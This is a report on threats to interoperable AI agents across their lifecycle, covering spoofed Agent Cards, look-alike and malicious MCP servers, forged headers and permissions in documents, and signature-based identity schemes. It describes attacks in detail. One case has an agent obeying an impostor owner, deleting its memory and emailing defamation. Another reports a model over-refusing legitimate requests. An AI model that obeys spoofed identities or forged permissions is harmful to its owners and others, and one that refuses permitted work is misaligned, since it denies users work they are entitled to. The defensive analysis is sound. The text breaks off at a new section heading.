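# Security threats in the life of an interoperable AI agent: spoofed identities, tampered interfaces, stale descriptions, expired credentials and orphaned registrations

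## What an agent publishes about itself, and the four phases of its life

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools or other agents. It is interoperable when programs from other makers can find it, learn what it does and send it work, without a developer writing custom code to connect each pair. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines interoperability as the ability of separate agents and systems to discover what each can do, share context and coordinate their actions.

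To make an agent interoperable, its owner publishes a document describing it, a network address, a login method and often a directory entry. The client, which is the agent or application that looks for help and sends the work, has no other information about the agent and often acts on these records without a person watching. An attacker can forge a record at the start or alter it later. The owner may also forget to update it when the agent changes, or disappear without removing it.

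### The protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. An MCP server supplies a tool definition for each tool it offers, consisting of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The language model reads these definitions to choose a tool. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, point out that the description is free text which MCP does not validate, and that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic identity for servers. A client's trust in a server therefore rests on the server's web address or its path on the local disk. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

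A large revision of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake, in which client and server exchanged versions and capabilities, and the session ID that every later request carried. Each request is now independent and carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and a client can call a new method, server/discover, to learn a server's capabilities beforehand. Some smaller changes bear more directly on whether records can be trusted. Tool lists now include a lifetime in milliseconds, a hint about how long a client may treat its copy as fresh. Clients must store each login credential under the authorization server that issued it and never present it to another. Servers should also include their name in every result, but that name is self-reported. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no requirement to sign tool definitions or prove a server's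 identity, so the gap that Shen and colleagues described in March 2026 is still open.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers how one agent hands a task to another. Its central record is the Agent Card, a JSON file (structured text that programs can read) at a fixed path on the agent's domain. The other agent is opaque to the client, which gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but sees nothing of that agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026 and added optional digital signatures on cards. In August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. More than 150 organizations back A2A, according to the Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and its production uses include Huawei's phone assistant,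 which passes work to agents inside apps.

The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) no longer exists as a separate project. IBM launched it in March 2025 to power BeeAI, an open-source agent platform, and it did much the same job as A2A over ordinary web requests. Blair and Segal (2025), in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, announced on 29 August that ACP was merging into A2A and that its team would wind down active development. The code repository, BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, has been read-only since 27 August 2025. ACP still matters to readers of older security literature, which treats it as a live protocol, and for any deployment that never migrated.

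The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is the most ambitious of these projects and the least settled. It dates from 2024 and is meant for agents that meet on the open internet with no prior relationship or central intermediary. Each agent has a decentralized identifier, explained below, and publishes an Agent Description that search services can crawl. Two agents can negotiate, in natural language, which protocol to use for the rest of their exchange. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a first draft of ANP's white paper in May 2025 (W3C, 2025). More than a year later, the group was still discussing the basics. Chang (2026), a leader of the project, reported that its meeting of 29 July 2026 dealt with a proposal to let ANP accept several kinds of identifier.

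### The records a client relies on

An invented example will illustrate the records. A small accounting firm owns the domain billing.example and runs an invoice agent there. Purchasing agents at other companies send it supplier invoices over A2A. The invoice agent checks the invoices, then pays them with a payment tool it reaches over MCP.

The firm chooses the agent's name. A2A has no global rule against two agents using the same name, whereas ANP's identifiers are unique by construction. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, an Agent Card must contain a name, a text description, a version number, the agent's capabilities and skills, its input and output formats, and at least one interface with its address. Provider, login methods and signatures are optional. The endpoint is the network address where the agent answers requests. Since A2A version 1.0, a card can list several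 endpoints in order of preference, and the client uses the first one whose transport it supports.

A credential is a token, key or certificate that shows who an agent is or what it may do. The firm holds a certificate for its domain, each purchasing agent holds a token for submitting invoices, and the invoice agent holds a token for the payment provider. A registration is the agent's entry in a registry, a directory that clients search by skill or provider. A2A's discovery documentation also allows a client to fetch the card directly from the domain or store the address in its own configuration. The documentation prescribes no standard interface for registries, so an owner who lists an agent in three of them may have to follow three different procedures to remove it.

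Most of the defences proposed for these records use a few cryptographic tools. A digital signature is a short string that the signer computes from a document and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A valid signature shows which key signed the document, but not whether the document is true.

A TLS certificate ties a public key to a domain name. A certificate authority issues one to an applicant who demonstrates control of the domain, and clients check it whenever they open an encrypted web connection. The certificate shows that the server belongs to the domain billing.example, but not that the accounting firm runs it.

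An access token is a string that an authorization server issues and a client attaches to its requests, usually under the OAuth 2.0 framework. It can include a scope (what the holder may do) and an expiry date. Anyone who obtains a "bearer" token, a common kind, can use it.

A decentralized identifier (DID) resolves to a document holding its owner's public keys. The owner proves its identity by signing with the matching private key. ANP's DID method, did:wba, stores that document at a web address, so in its basic form the identifier is only as secure as the domain hosting the document.

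### Creation, operation, update, termination

Ehtesham and colleagues divide the life of an agent into four phases, and what happens to the records differs in each.

At creation, the accounting firm that owns the invoice agent places an Agent Card at the fixed path on billing.example, starts the service at the endpoint in the card, sets up the login method that the card names and enters the agent in two registries. Under ANP, the firm would first generate a DID and publish the DID document. A client that arrives at this stage has no history to compare against, so it takes whatever it finds first to be the invoice agent.

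During operation, clients read the records. A purchasing agent fetches the card, compares the skills with its task, picks an endpoint, obtains a token and sends an invoice. It will probably keep a copy of the card, since A2A's documentation advises servers to state how long a copy stays valid and clients to ask again after that time. Registries, search indexes and configuration files also hold copies, so the firm now controls only one of several versions of its description.

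In the update phase the owner changes the records. For an A2A agent this means raising the version number in the card, adding or dropping skills and login methods, and ideally warning clients about features that are being phased out. ANP relies on crawlers to spread much of the news, and they pick up a new description on their next visit. In the invoice agent's case, the firm switches to another payment provider. The payment tool keeps its old name, but its definition gains an extra input field and the money takes a different route. The purchasing agents see none of this. A2A does not expose what an agent uses internally, so the Agent Card need not mention the payment tool. An accurate card can therefore stay the same through a change that its readers would care about.

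At termination, the owner finishes or closes open tasks, removes or archives the description, revokes the credentials and deletes the registrations. Under ANP, the owner also removes or archives the DID document. When the accounting firm retires the invoice agent, it switches off the service and deletes the card, but it overlooks one of the two registries and never cancels the token at the payment provider. A year later the firm lets billing.example lapse, and a stranger registers the domain.

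The protocols differ in how much of this they specify, but their rules for the start of an agent's life are much firmer than those for its end. MCP's formal lifecycle of initialization, operation and shutdown covered only a single connection, and the July 2026 revision removed the initialization handshake. The same revision introduced the states "Active", "Deprecated" and "Removed" for features of the protocol, with at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. But these states don't cover servers, which their owners can still shut down without notice. A2A's discovery guide explains how to publish, find, protect and cache a card, but not how to withdraw one. Ehtesham and colleagues describe an orderly shutdown for ANP in some detail, but the protocol is still a draft.

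### Two attempts to classify the threats

Ehtesham and colleagues give each protocol a table of threats by phase. The one for ANP covers most of the ground between a forged identity and an abandoned one:

| Phase | Threat | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Identity spoofing | An attacker forges a DID document, or its host is insecure, and clients mistake one agent for another | Hosting over HTTPS, a check against DNS records, signatures on DID documents |
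| Operation | Unverified agents | An attacker gets round the DID check or presents false credentials | Authentication with the keys in the DID document, human authorization for sensitive actions |
| Operation | Interface tampering | An agent alters its structured interface, or someone injects text into a natural-language one | Signed interfaces, access logs that record the source |
| Update | Stale descriptions | Outdated or manipulated metadata misleads clients | Automatic re-crawling, comparison with known-good hashes |
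| Termination | Orphaned identifiers | Expired DIDs or agent descriptions persist in registries or caches | Expiry timestamps, a revocation signal at deregistration |

Ehtesham and colleagues propose this classification and its remedies, but they did not count incidents or test the remedies, so the table does not show which threats are common or which defences work.

Some of the remedies also look doubtful. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and comparing hashes shows whether a description has changed. This can't catch a stale description, which has not changed when it should have and so still matches its known-good hash. Re-crawling, the other half of that remedy, helps if the owner has corrected the original. In the last row, a revocation signal at deregistration requires an owner who is still around and remembers to deregister, and an orphaned identifier has no such owner.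 The expiry timestamp is sounder because it works without anyone having to act.

The tables for the other protocols overlap with this one. The A2A table lists forged Agent Cards at creation, hidden skills and outdated configurations at update, and tokens or registrations that outlast the agent at termination. The ACP table is similar. The MCP table is the longest, with sixteen threats, including tools that turn malicious after a client has validated them and old privileges that remain after an update. It stops at the update phase, so it has no row for a server that shuts down.

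A later comparison, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), also leaves out termination. It assesses MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol whose agents share documents that define how they will communicate. It identifies twelve risks, four each for creation, operation and update, and rates the likelihood and impact of each risk in each protocol from 1 to 3. The two ratings are multiplied, and a product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

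At creation, ANP has the lowest risk, rated low to medium, because its identifiers rest on cryptographic keys. A2A falls in the middle, and MCP and Agora have the highest risk because a newcomer can register with little or no proof of identity. In operation, MCP and Agora again rate high, A2A moderate and ANP mixed. In the update phase, all four protocols carry medium to high risk, and ANP loses much of its advantage despite having the strongest identities. Anbiaee and colleagues attribute the risk in this phase to a lack of coordinated revocation and version management.

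These ratings are expert judgement. Anbiaee and colleagues state that they derived them from the protocols' specifications and design, without incident data. Part of their reasoning is also out of date. They marked A2A down because nobody signs its cards, but version 1.0 has since made signing possible, though not compulsory.

The researchers ran one experiment, on MCP. A client had to authorize a payment while two servers, one legitimate and one hostile, offered a tool of the same name. When the client took the first match, the payment request went to the hostile server in all 100 trials if that server was listed first, and in none if it was listed second. When the client instead scored the tools' descriptions, it always chose whichever server had added reassuring phrases. With identical descriptions and a random choice between them, the hostile server received 52 of 100 requests. These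 percentages follow almost directly from the selection rules the researchers picked (a coin toss between two servers should come out near half), so they don't indicate how often real clients go wrong. The experiment does show that an attacker could misdirect the payment without breaking encryption or compromising a machine, and that nothing in MCP itself prevented it.

### Five ways for a record to fail

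Neither scheme quite separates the failures by what a client would have to check. For instance, the ANP table puts "outdated or manipulated" metadata in a single row, although metadata becomes outdated through neglect and is manipulated in an attack. Sorting the failures by how the record became wrong gives five kinds, all of which can affect the invoice agent.

A record can be false from the start. For example, a fraudster sets up a card for "the invoice agent of billing.example" on a lookalike domain, and a purchasing agent finds it in a registry. This is spoofing, which means falsely claiming to be a particular agent, owner or publisher. Comparing the card with an earlier copy doesn't reveal the fraud, because the earlier copy was false too, so the client needs proof of who published the card.

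Someone can alter a record later. The payment tool was genuine when its user approved it, but its definition or destination then changed under the same name, without notice to clients. Such a change may be an honest business decision, as it was at the accounting firm, or the second step of a fraud. A stored fingerprint of the approved definition can reveal changes to the text, but not changes to what the tool does if the text stays the same.

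A record can also go out of date without anyone altering it. Suppose the firm stops handling foreign-currency invoices and corrects its card, but a purchasing agent keeps using the copy it saved in the spring. That copy is authentic and any signature on it is still valid, but the information is no longer true. The purchasing agent will find out only by checking the source again or by sending an invoice that fails.

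The token at the payment provider poses a different problem. Nothing about it is inaccurate, but it is still valid even though the invoice agent it was issued to is gone. Whoever holds the token can use it to authorize payments until it expires or someone revokes it. Ehtesham and colleagues' ANP table has no row for this threat during the agent's working life, but their MCP table lists it as "privilege persistence".

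The last case is the forgotten registry entry, which has no owner. For the first year it leads to a dead address, which is only a nuisance. Then the stranger buys billing.example, obtains a genuine TLS certificate for it and puts a new Agent Card at the old path, so the registration works again. A purchasing agent that checks only the domain and its certificate will find nothing wrong and send its invoices to the new owner.

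## Identity spoofing: passing as another agent, publisher or owner

Spoofing requires an identity that belongs to someone else, a signal suggesting that the spoofer holds it (a name, a web domain, a line in a message), and a reader who acts on the signal. Only the claim of identity has to be false, so a fraudster's version of the invoice agent can list the right skills, formats and version number. It probably will, because copying the genuine Agent Card is the easiest way to make a fake one.

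*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) defines spoofing in discovery more broadly, as forging or manipulating the metadata that identifies and locates agents. That definition would include editing an agent's genuine card, but this is better treated as a separate failure because comparing the card with a stored copy can reveal the change.

In a Sybil attack, an attacker runs many identities at once, and the harm comes from their number. The identities don't need to imitate anyone. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro described a campaign on GitHub, the code-hosting site, whose operators had made fake projects look popular. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like a farm of accounts created in batches, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026).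 Requiring each account to prove its identity with a cryptographic key wouldn't help much, because one operator can hold a thousand keys.

An agent that exaggerates its abilities under its own name isn't spoofing. If the accounting firm's card listed foreign-currency payments that the agent can't make, the purchasing agents would still reach the right firm, and any signature on the card would be valid. *A2ASECBENCH* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for A2A systems, similarly distinguishes spoofing, where the card itself is inauthentic, from "capability cloaking", where a registered agent's card conceals some of its abilities.

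### Look-alike names in registries

Many registries and code-hosting sites let almost anyone publish, so an attacker can pass as another publisher simply by picking a name that people will mistake for the real one. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the official MCP server for GitHub is @modelcontextprotocol/server-github. The part before the slash is a scope, and only its holder can publish under it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes a package that took the unscoped name mcp-server-github to catch people looking for the official one. A script that ran on installation sent out the computer's name and the current folder, even if nobody started the server or connected a model to it.

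A careful user would have noticed the missing scope, the part of the name that identifies the publisher, but that check works only if the right firm holds the scope. In scope squatting, someone else claims it, and everything published under it looks official. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the practice on ClawHub, a public registry of add-on skills for agents. Users can do little about this from the name alone, so the registry would have to verify that whoever applies for a company's name acts for that company.

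Attackers also copy whole projects. In February 2026 the security firm Straiker reported that someone had cloned an MCP server for health data from the Oura Ring, a fitness tracker, and added malware that steals credentials (*SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). The attacker used fake GitHub accounts to vouch for the clone, and it got into legitimate MCP registries. Anyone who compared the two projects could have seen that the original author was missing from the clone's list of contributors.

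Attackers now do this kind of copying at scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects in an operation called FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or skills, in a wave that peaked in April 2026, and these appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Island also measured over 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but a download does not necessarily mean an infection.

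A campaign that Apiiro named MIOU included two MCP servers that posed as helpers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster, offering to check a trader's volume, points and eligibility for token giveaways. They are a borderline case of spoofing, since a tool for Lighter need not come from Lighter. Their makers seem to have relied more on visibility than on impersonation. A MIOU project came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried, and a bot wrote nearly all of the code changes, which kept the projects looking active.

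A user had to copy one of these servers from GitHub and add it to the settings of a coding agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent started the server, hidden code fetched two programs. One stole data from the computer, and the other replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of the attackers' addresses. In Apiiro's test the malware launched before the agent's first tool call, so a prompt asking the user to approve that call would have come too late.

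The attackers' 23 addresses received about $49,900 from February onwards, at mid-November prices. The Hacker News notes that this is the amount received, not victims' total losses. The two MCP servers may account for little of it, because the campaign had 36 live projects when Apiiro reported it, including trading bots and wallet tools (ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026)).

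In the npm, Oura and MIOU cases, the attackers needed a person to install something and did not need to fool a model. A squatted scope also takes effect at installation. Instructions that make the model more suspicious would therefore have stopped none of these attacks if a person did the installing. Island uses the term "AgentBaiting" for a newer situation, in which the agent itself looks for a new capability and a model chooses between the genuine project and the copy.

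### Forged descriptions

A fake Agent Card is the agent-to-agent equivalent of a fake package. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a forged card in another firm's name at the standard path on a malicious domain. The attacker then receives the tasks and data meant for that firm.

Li and colleagues tested whether models can pick out the genuine card. They had a language model write a card for an invented agent, then made near-copies with one change each, such as a Cyrillic letter in the name that looks like the Latin one, a longer web address, a higher version number or a different capability setting. A model then had to choose one card for a task, and the attack succeeded if it didn't choose the original. Across 300 tasks in travel, healthcare and finance, the attack succeeded about 82%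 of the time, averaged over the models tested. These dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Grok 4 did best.

This sounds like a devastating result until one works out what blind guessing would achieve. With *k* forged cards beside one genuine card, a random choice is wrong with probability *k*/(*k* + 1):

| Forged cards | Genuine card missed | Missed by random choice |
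|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 82% in the main test, 99% in a separate ranking test | 91% |

The models did about as well as guessing, and sometimes a little worse when there were many forgeries. For example, a forged card with a higher version number might have looked like the better choice.

One should also expect the model to do little better than guess, because the cards contained little evidence of which was the original. Version 1.0.1 is no less authentic than version 1.0.0. Li and colleagues also wrote stricter instructions for the model to check signatures, the publisher's key history and the use of encrypted web addresses. But their template for the genuine cards had no signature and an unencrypted address, so a model that followed these instructions exactly would have had to reject every card, including the genuine one.

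The experiment is therefore more a test of the cards than of the models. A better model might spot the Cyrillic letter or the strange web address, and a few lines of ordinary code could too, but no model can tell from the text of an unsigned card who published it. The attack also succeeded 98% of the time on ANP's agent descriptions, but Li and colleagues do not mention any check of the decentralized identifiers meant to prevent it.

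*We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that the benchmark measures the problem but offers no way to validate a card before a client uses it, and proposes a tool that does this.

### A second invoice agent

Suppose a fraudster registers billings.example, one letter away from the accounting firm's billing.example. He copies the firm's Agent Card, changes the name from "Invoice Agent" to "Invoicing Agent", replaces the endpoint with his own and lists the altered card in a registry. A purchasing agent that has sent invoices to the real firm for a year then searches that registry for the invoice agent.

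The search returns two entries with almost the same name and identical skills. A cautious client would stop and ask someone. A client built to pick the best match will pick one, and the card tests suggest it may well pick the wrong one. If the genuine firm never joined this registry, the search returns only the fake, so the client has no duplicate to notice.

The client then fetches the card from billings.example, before any invoice has left the company. This is the earliest point at which it could reliably discover the fraud, provided that its company keeps the firm's domain on file from the contract. A program should check that the two domains match exactly, since a model reading two long addresses might overlook one letter.

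Opening the encrypted connection reveals nothing. The certificate belongs to billings.example, and so does the server.

The next clue might come at login. If the fake card names the fraudster's own login server, a client that stores its tokens by issuer (as MCP has required since July 2026) will find no token for this agent, which is odd for a firm it has dealt with for a year. But the fraudster could instead name the genuine firm's login server. The client would then find its usual token and send it to the fraudster, who could use it at the real invoice agent if it was an ordinary bearer token.

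After that, the client is unlikely to notice the fraud. It sends the invoice, and the fraudster's agent reports the task as received, in progress and completed, just as the real agent would. A2A doesn't let the client see the work behind those reports. The client learns of the fraud when a supplier complains that the invoice hasn't been paid.

A company dealing with the firm for the first time has no saved domain or token. It needs a link to the firm from outside the registry, such as a domain printed in a contract, or a signature or decentralized identifier tied to a key it already has reason to trust.

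### Claiming to be the owner

A client or user can also use spoofing to deceive an agent about who is giving it orders. The invoice agent might receive a message from someone posing as the firm's finance director, telling it to send this week's payments to a new account. Its response depends on how it recognizes its owner.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested identity spoofing on live agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat channels, memory files and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and people talked to it mainly on Discord, a chat platform. The main spoofing case involved Ash, an agent that used the model Kimi K2.5.

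A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps its user ID when its display name changes, so Ash noticed the switch and refused again.

The researcher, still using the name "Chris", opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. Ash inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that this was its owner, and did not check further. It began a shutdown and deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and character, as the impostor instructed. The impostor was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

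Ash had been able to use a user ID in the first channel but failed in the second because it had nothing to compare the ID with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, which apply in every channel. This would probably have stopped the attack on Discord, but it is harder to do for an agent that works across several platforms, some of which may have no stable identifier.

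In another case from the same study, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and described an invented emergency that included defamatory claims about someone. The agent emailed the claims to its full mailing list and beyond. The owner's authority was also visible in a case without spoofing. A different researcher pressed Ash for over an hour to leave the server, and Ash agreed to go, but one message from its real owner, Chris, reversed that at once.

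These are individual cases from an exploratory study, so they show that owner spoofing can work but not how often it does. The setting was also tougher than the one OpenClaw's developers had in mind. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the project's security policy assumes a personal assistant with "one trusted operator", whereas Ash shared a chat server with people who were trying to break it.

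Siu and colleagues also traced what sender information OpenClaw and three related systems pass to the model. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to block certain owner-only tools. The model receives only the message text, as it does in NemoClaw, which is built on OpenClaw. IronClaw keeps a stable user ID internally but drops it before the message reaches the model. SecLawAI adds a chat number and the sender's first name, which it does not verify and which many people may share. Ash evidently had access to Discord user IDs, so the version or the Discord connection in that study presumably differed from the code Siu and colleagues examined.

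### False labels in the text a model reads

Labelling each text with its author would close part of this gap, but attackers could counterfeit the labels. A model receives the genuine label and the document as one stretch of text, so an outsider who writes the document can include a false label in it.

Siu and colleagues tested this in a fictional consulting firm. A user asks the model to read a document and carry out the tasks in it, such as forwarding a client's contact list. The runtime, the program that runs the model and handles its tools, places a header above the document. The header names the author and shows whether the runtime has verified that person. The model also gets a list of the session's permissions. Under its instructions, only the runtime's own header counts, and no text in a document can extend the permissions.

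In 15 scenarios, the document came from an unverified outsider and began with a false header naming a verified colleague, just below the genuine header marking the author as unverified. In 15 others, the document contained a false notice that the session now had the permission it lacked. Only the false header is spoofing in the strict sense, since the false notice misrepresents the session's permissions rather than the author's identity.

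Ten models each ran all 30 scenarios, and in 25 of the 300 runs the model did what the forger wanted. The false header succeeded in 8 of 150 runs and the false permission in 17 of 150. DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.7 accounted for 20 of the 25 failures, while six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none. Each model faced each forgery only 15 times, so a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to 18% for that forgery.

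The rate of 25 in 300 may not be the effect of forging a label, because the models also acted on some unauthorized requests when nobody had forged anything. In the benchmark's main tests, with the same genuine labels, they carried out about 8% of requests from unverified authors and 17% of requests that exceeded the session's permissions. With forgeries, the rates were 5% and 11%. The comparison is loose, because the main tests used 45 scenarios of each type and the forgery test used only 15, which may have been easier. Still, these results give no sign that the forgeries made matters worse, and the forgeries may even have made some models more likely to refuse. Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorized requests in the benchmark as a whole, yet it followed just 4 of 30 forgeries.

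A model can also avoid following forgeries by refusing too many requests. GPT-5.4 followed none, but with the same labels it completed only a third of the requests it should have carried out.

These forgeries were simple, and Siu and colleagues expect that cleverer wording, or a false label in the middle of a long document, would succeed more often. An attacker may not even need a forgery, because the models carried out about 60% of unauthorized requests when they received no labels, as in the four systems whose code the researchers examined.

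The runtime can stop the false permission without relying on the model. It checks each tool call against its own list of permissions, which no document can change, and blocks any call the list doesn't allow. The false header is harder to stop this way, because the runtime would have to work out which document caused the model to make the call.

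## How an agent proves its identity, and what the proof leaves open

Most proofs of an agent's identity rest on a signature made with a private key, because an impostor can copy a name, a description or a line in a header but not a key that its owner keeps secret. Checking the signature is reliable, and most problems come from working out who owns the key.

### Signing an Agent Card

Suppose the accounting firm wants purchasing agents to recognize its Agent Card wherever they find a copy. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out how to sign and check a card:

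1. The firm's software puts the card into a canonical form, a single fixed way of writing it. Otherwise two programs might write the same card with the fields in a different order, and a signature over one version would fail on the other. The software leaves out the signatures field and most fields that only hold a default value, sorts the rest alphabetically and removes needless spaces. Required fields stay even if they are empty.
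2. It writes a short header with the signing algorithm and an ID for the key. The header may also give a web address where clients can download the public key.
3. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop, signs the result with the private key, and publishes the signature and header inside the card.
4. A client finds the public key, either at the address in the header or in its own store of trusted keys. It then rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature against it.

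In symbols, the firm computes

signature = Sign(private key, encode(header) + "." + encode(canonical card)).

The canonical form is easy to get wrong. If the firm's library drops an empty field and the client's library keeps it, the client will reject a genuine card.

Signing a card is optional. Clients "should" verify at least one signature before they trust a card, and they "should" fetch keys over an encrypted connection. In internet standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reason. Clients must never use a key that has expired or that its owner has revoked.

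In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing cards and verifying them are separate settings, and a developer has to turn on each one and install an extra package, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A client with verification turned on refuses every unsigned card. Otherwise, an attacker who had altered a card could delete the signature to avoid detection. But this also shuts out legitimate agents whose owners never signed their cards. As a compromise, a client could record which agents have used signed cards before and require signatures only from those.

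Unlike TLS, which protects the card only in transit, a signature stays with the card, so a client can check a copy it got from a registry or saved to disk months ago. AG2 checks such copies too.

### Logging in with did:wba

The signature on an agent's card may be old, and it doesn't show that the agent responding currently holds the key. The agent has to sign new data to show that. ANP's did:wba login requires the client to do this, while the client identifies the service by its domain name and TLS certificate.

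In a draft by the W3C Community Group that works on agent protocols, the login starts from the client's identifier, such as did:wba:buyer.example:purchasing for a purchasing agent. Anyone can convert this identifier into the address of a did.json file on buyer.example, which lists the agent's public keys.

When the purchasing agent first contacts the invoice agent, it combines a nonce (a random value used once), the time, the service's domain and its own identifier. It puts these into canonical form, hashes them, signs the hash and attaches the signature to its request. The invoice agent's server downloads did.json, finds the right key and checks the signature. If the server keeps a record of nonces, it can reject a login that someone has recorded and sent again. Otherwise, it can supply its own nonce, which adds an extra exchange.

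The server may then return a bearer token, which the purchasing agent sends with later requests instead of signing them. In the draft's example, the token lasts a day, and the server can tie it to something like an IP address to make it less useful to a thief.

ANP's specification has changed since this draft. According to its *Appendix B*, did:wba logins now use HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing parts of a web request, and an identifier can contain a fingerprint of the public key. If an attacker takes over buyer.example, he can replace the key file, but his new key won't match the fingerprint in the identifier that other agents have stored.

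The same appendix tells developers to accept plain did:web identifiers, an older type that also resolves to a file on a web domain but needs no fingerprint. It recommends the fingerprint for new deployments that want the stronger link. A client therefore can't assume every identifier on the network has this protection.

### Credentials from a third party

A did:wba login shows that the purchasing agent controls a key listed on buyer.example, but not who built the agent, which model it runs on or whether it can do the job. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside issuer that checks claims about these things.

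The agent's controller first creates two key pairs, one administrative and one operational. The administrative key can change the agent's identity record, called a DID document, which the controller registers on a blockchain. The agent uses only the operational key, for everyday signing. An attacker who steals that key from the agent can sign as the agent but can't change its DID document.

The agent then asks an issuer for verifiable credentials, which are statements about the agent that the issuer signs. The issuer obtains a signed statement from the controller, tries the tools the agent lists and runs benchmark tests. If the model's output carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that shows which model wrote the text, the issuer also checks the model by sending a fresh prompt and looking for the watermark in the answer.

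To verify an agent, another agent sends it a nonce. The agent replies with its credentials and the nonce in a signed message. The verifier looks up the agent's operational key and checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that each credential concerns that agent, has not expired and comes from an issuer on the verifier's own trusted list.

Xu and colleagues also want the verifier to know what state the agent is in. The verifier can set a small task that requires particular tools, such as looking up the date and hashing a text, and measure how long the agent takes to answer. The two agents can also compare hashes of their conversation to check whether either has lost part of it. In the task, the verifier checks only the response, so an agent could pass by handing the work to another agent.

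On an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one US dollar. Xu and colleagues also prove that a forger's chance of success is negligible, assuming that signatures and watermarks are secure and that controllers and issuers do their work correctly. The proof therefore doesn't cover a fraudster who deceives an issuer, and it doesn't establish which issuers a verifier should put on the list.

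### A registry that signs each agent's limits

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, give the issuing role to a registry. Their Global Agent Registry (GAR) signs an Agent Identity Card for each agent, which is a different document from A2A's Agent Card:

AIC = Sign_GAR(DID ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

DID is the agent's identifier, K_pub is its public key, and S_max is the largest set of permissions it may ever have. The symbol ‖ means the registry joins these items before signing them.

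Suppose S_max allows the invoice agent to read invoices and submit payments. If a careless administrator at the accounting firm later writes a policy that also lets it change suppliers' bank details, any system that checks the identity card would still refuse those changes, because local policy can only narrow S_max. If the invoice agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent can't have permissions that its parent lacks.

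The registry checks the developer's signature, a hash of the agent's code and the login of the person who operates the agent before it signs. It also records where the agent will run. Skills and tools get separate credentials, signed by the skill's author or the tool's provider. Each credential names the one agent that may present it, so another agent can't use a copy.

Zou and colleagues argue that a forger would have to defeat all four identity checks at once, which is true if the forger applies to the registry in the normal way. They describe the four parts as independently verifiable, but the formula contains only one signature, the registry's, so someone who stole the registry's key could skip the checks and issue any card. Also, a matching code hash on the day of issue doesn't show what the agent is running a month later.

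InterSAGE is still a design. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs, performance tests and deployment experience to later publications.

### What registries check before listing an agent

The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires much less. It ties each server's name to an account or a domain. A developer publishing under io.github.alice has to log in to GitHub as alice. To publish under example.billing, the reversed form of its domain billing.example, the accounting firm has to put a public key in the domain's DNS records or on its website and sign with the matching private key. The registry also checks that the listed package contains the server's name, so that people can't list someone else's package as their own.

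These checks make scope squatting harder, because a stranger can't publish under a company's domain. But a stranger can still open a GitHub account with a similar name, and the owner of the lookalike domain billings.example would pass the checks because he owns that domain.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) relies on certificates. In the original proposal, which Huang, Habler and two co-authors published in May 2025, an agent's name includes its provider, capability and version. A registration authority checks the applicant, and a certificate authority issues a certificate for the agent's key. A client that looks up the name gets a signed answer with the endpoint and the certificate, and checks both.

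A later version of ANS ties every name to a web domain and gives the agent two certificates. An ordinary TLS certificate covers the domain, and a second certificate covers one version of the agent, so the owner needs a new one for each release. The registration authority also enters each registration in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Owners who watch the log can discover that someone has registered an agent on their domain.

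### Signing requests to ordinary websites

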